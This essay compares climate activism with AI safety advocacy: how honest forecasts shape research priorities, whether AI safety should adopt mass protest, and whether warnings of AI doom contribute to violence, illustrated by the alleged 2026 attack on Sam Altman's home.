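Suppose a climate activist cheers herself up by deciding that warming will stop at 2°C. Her decision doesn't affect UNEP's projections, which other people make from data on emissions and policies. It might lead her to neglect flood defences, but the power plant she is trying to close still emits just as much carbon dioxide.

For anyone planning a strategy, the most important difference between climate work and AI safety is that many people in AI safety make the forecasts themselves and use them to choose what to work on. If they become more optimistic for the sake of morale, they may choose the wrong work.

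Imagine a research manager who can fund one of two projects. The first improves existing safety methods and would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but only if those methods are already nearly good enough. The second develops ways for governments to verify that companies have paused. It would lower the risk by 1 point, but only if existing methods fall far short. She thinks there is a 20% chance existing methods are nearly good enough.

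| Her estimate that existing methods nearly suffice | Expected value of improving them | Expected value of verifying a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (her honest view) | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% (adopted to keep her team cheerful) | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

If her honest view was right, the second estimate leads her to fund the wrong project and give up half the good she could have done. Hope may make her team work harder, but they would have to achieve twice as much to make up the loss.

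*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary of Yudkowsky's essay, explains why such errors spread. People base beliefs on their other beliefs, so someone who insists that survival is likely will start making other poor predictions about AI. The summary describes Yudkowsky's change of goal as safer.

Changing the goal can also misdirect people, because log-odds can rate a tiny gain in probability when the odds are very poor above a much larger gain when the odds are even. Log-odds may help people stay motivated, but the change in probability is a better way to compare projects.

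A gloomy forecast can also change what people work on. In 2024 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, announced that it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Its leaders had come to doubt that researchers could solve alignment in time. The change was sensible if they were right, but if they were too pessimistic, the field lost research it needed.

Despair can also make reckless plans look reasonable. A commenter on Ladish's essay pointed out that people usually fail to ask whether someone else will find a better approach, rather than consciously deciding that nobody will, and a harmful plan then looks like the only one left. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern but worried more that Yudkowsky's pessimism would stop people from trying to come up with good plans.

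Climate scientists also make forecasts that affect their own choices, but they can check their work against measured temperatures. *To Address AI Risks* notes that nobody can measure AI risk in the same way, so if somebody slightly raises their estimate of a project's chances of success for comfort, the error may go unnoticed for years. A team could guard against this by asking people outside the project for an estimate before committing to it.

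The hope most closely tied to climate engagement is hope about taking action, which doesn't require expecting a good outcome. So a manager can give newcomers training and achievable tasks without changing the forecast.

### Few developers, large promises and divided experts

Billions of people cause greenhouse gas emissions, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests this may make AI the easier problem to solve. Safety measures should also cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system, according to *To Address AI Risks*.

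Yudkowsky objects that AI companies are easy to replace. If one closed, its researchers would move to rivals and other companies would buy its share of the chips. The small number of developers therefore helps governments that can restrict all of them at once, but not a campaign that defeats only one.

The promised benefits of AI are also larger than those of fossil fuels, which makes it harder to ask for restraint. As *Notes from the other existential risk* puts it, "Nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer". Fossil fuels keep people warm and mobile, but solar panels and batteries can increasingly do the same for less money. *To Address AI Risks* doubts that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI.

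Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* helped start the debate, discusses the argument that even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium. People who expect AI to cure major diseases can reply that people will also die if those cures are delayed. The promised benefits also affect morale. Ladish says that imagining a glorious future helps him get up in the morning, while few climate campaigners can hope for more than avoiding damage. But the hope of such a future also gives people a motive to underestimate the risk.

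Experts agree less about AI than about climate change. Almost all climate scientists think humans are the main cause of warming. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity as a whole. Lawfare likewise says there is no proof of the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Others who work on the problem take the danger very seriously, and Dahlgren cites Shlegeris's estimate of a 40% chance that AI takes over.

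The comparison is a little unfair, because climate scientists agree about what causes warming, but not about whether civilisation will collapse. Still, a climate doomer can't reasonably hope that the physics of warming is wrong, while someone with a very high P(doom) can reasonably suspect that their own estimate is too high, given the disagreement about AI risk. That doubt is a reason to keep working.

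### Whether to copy climate's mass protests

People in AI safety long preferred to persuade companies and officials in private. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the achievements of this approach included President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration easily undid. The writer Erik Hoel argued in 2023 that AI safety should learn from climate activists, whose effective methods he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage".

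Supporters of a movement also point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to publish safety plans and undergo yearly audits. AI companies fought it, and the governor vetoed it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* concludes that moderate proposals fail too, so advocates need public pressure.

A disaster may not create that pressure by itself. Waging Nonviolence (2025) predicts that an AI movement will grow after a shocking event, as the anti-nuclear movement did after Chernobyl. But *Notes from the other existential risk* says that Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods did not bring change on the scale of the climate problem. It argues that a crisis leads to major change only when a movement and workable ideas are ready.

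Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* makes the main case against a mass movement. Movements need a demand that stays the same for years, but useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Supporters also can't see whether the risk of extinction has fallen, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. Leicht therefore expects a mass movement to drift towards issues with more popular appeal.

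He also fears that it would damage the support AI regulation already has. In 2025, 99 US senators voted against a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because public opposition to the ban looked spontaneous. Leicht thinks supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition if a well-funded movement had organised it. This objection is weaker than his first, since most successful movements have had organisers and funders, and politicians still listened to them.

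Recent protests offer some support to both sides. On 5 December 2026 hundreds of people marched through London with giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg (Murden 2026, *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*). Extinction Rebellion helped to organise the march (Mills 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The other organiser, Pull The Plug, published an invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, which mentioned misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage, and offered marchers a climate bloc. It did not mention extinction, which fits Leicht's prediction.

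Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports such broad coalitions. In it, the organiser Alex McCoy says that talk of extinction won't get "hundreds of people to show up to a protest". Yet Mills reports that about 1,000 people attended a rally on 21 November at which PauseAI demanded a moratorium on advanced AI. Some of them may have come because of their jobs or their children, but the demand, which grew out of fear of extinction, evidently didn't deter them. Both events were far smaller than the climate strikes of 2019.

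Climate may not be the best movement to copy. *Go Mobilize* studies the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, when protesters, like PauseAI today, were trying to stop a profitable new technology. Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI's American branch, began his career in environmental policy. He told Transformer that AI must not become as politically polarised in the United States as climate change has.

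### Does talk of AI doom lead to violence?

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the man had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, including one that read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

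Critics blamed the warnings for the attack. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. The investor Garry Tan went further in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calling the attack "the predictable endpoint" of an ideology. He also described the suspect as a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies.

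Defenders replied that environmentalists have issued dire warnings for decades with little violence against people. *You can't trust violence* notes that even "ecoterrorism" has mostly meant arson and tree-spiking (driving metal into trees to deter loggers). *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that oil executives did not face more attacks as the climate movement grew, and suggests that organising gives frustrated people an outlet other than violence.

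The climate record on violence is reassuring, but it may not apply to AI. Responsibility for emissions is spread across the world, while warnings about AI often focus on a few companies with famous leaders. An unstable person may find it easier to imagine that attacking one of them would help. Threats against AI companies were already rising by July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026), though people are angry with these companies for many reasons.

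Yudkowsky argues that such an attack would be immoral and also could not help, because other researchers would continue the work and the public would turn against the cause. Zvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, also calls violence both immoral and ineffective. Research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns generally succeed more often than violent ones, but *You can't trust violence* acknowledges that those campaigns sought independence or a change of regime, so it is unclear how well the finding applies to AI policy.

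One attack can't show how often warnings lead to violence, because vast numbers of people have heard them and attacked nobody. Other messages may also contribute. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that presenting AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. That message often comes from AI enthusiasts, but like doomism, it suggests that ordinary people can't change what is coming.

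Valerie Sizemore, who helps lead the protest group Stop AI, told Goldman that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Organising is not a complete safeguard, though. In 2025 one of Stop AI's co-founders reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, allegedly assaulted a colleague and disappeared. But the people around him noticed, which may not happen when somebody reads the same warnings alone. Stop AI removed him, and the activist who wrote *You can't trust violence* phoned AI companies to warn their security teams.
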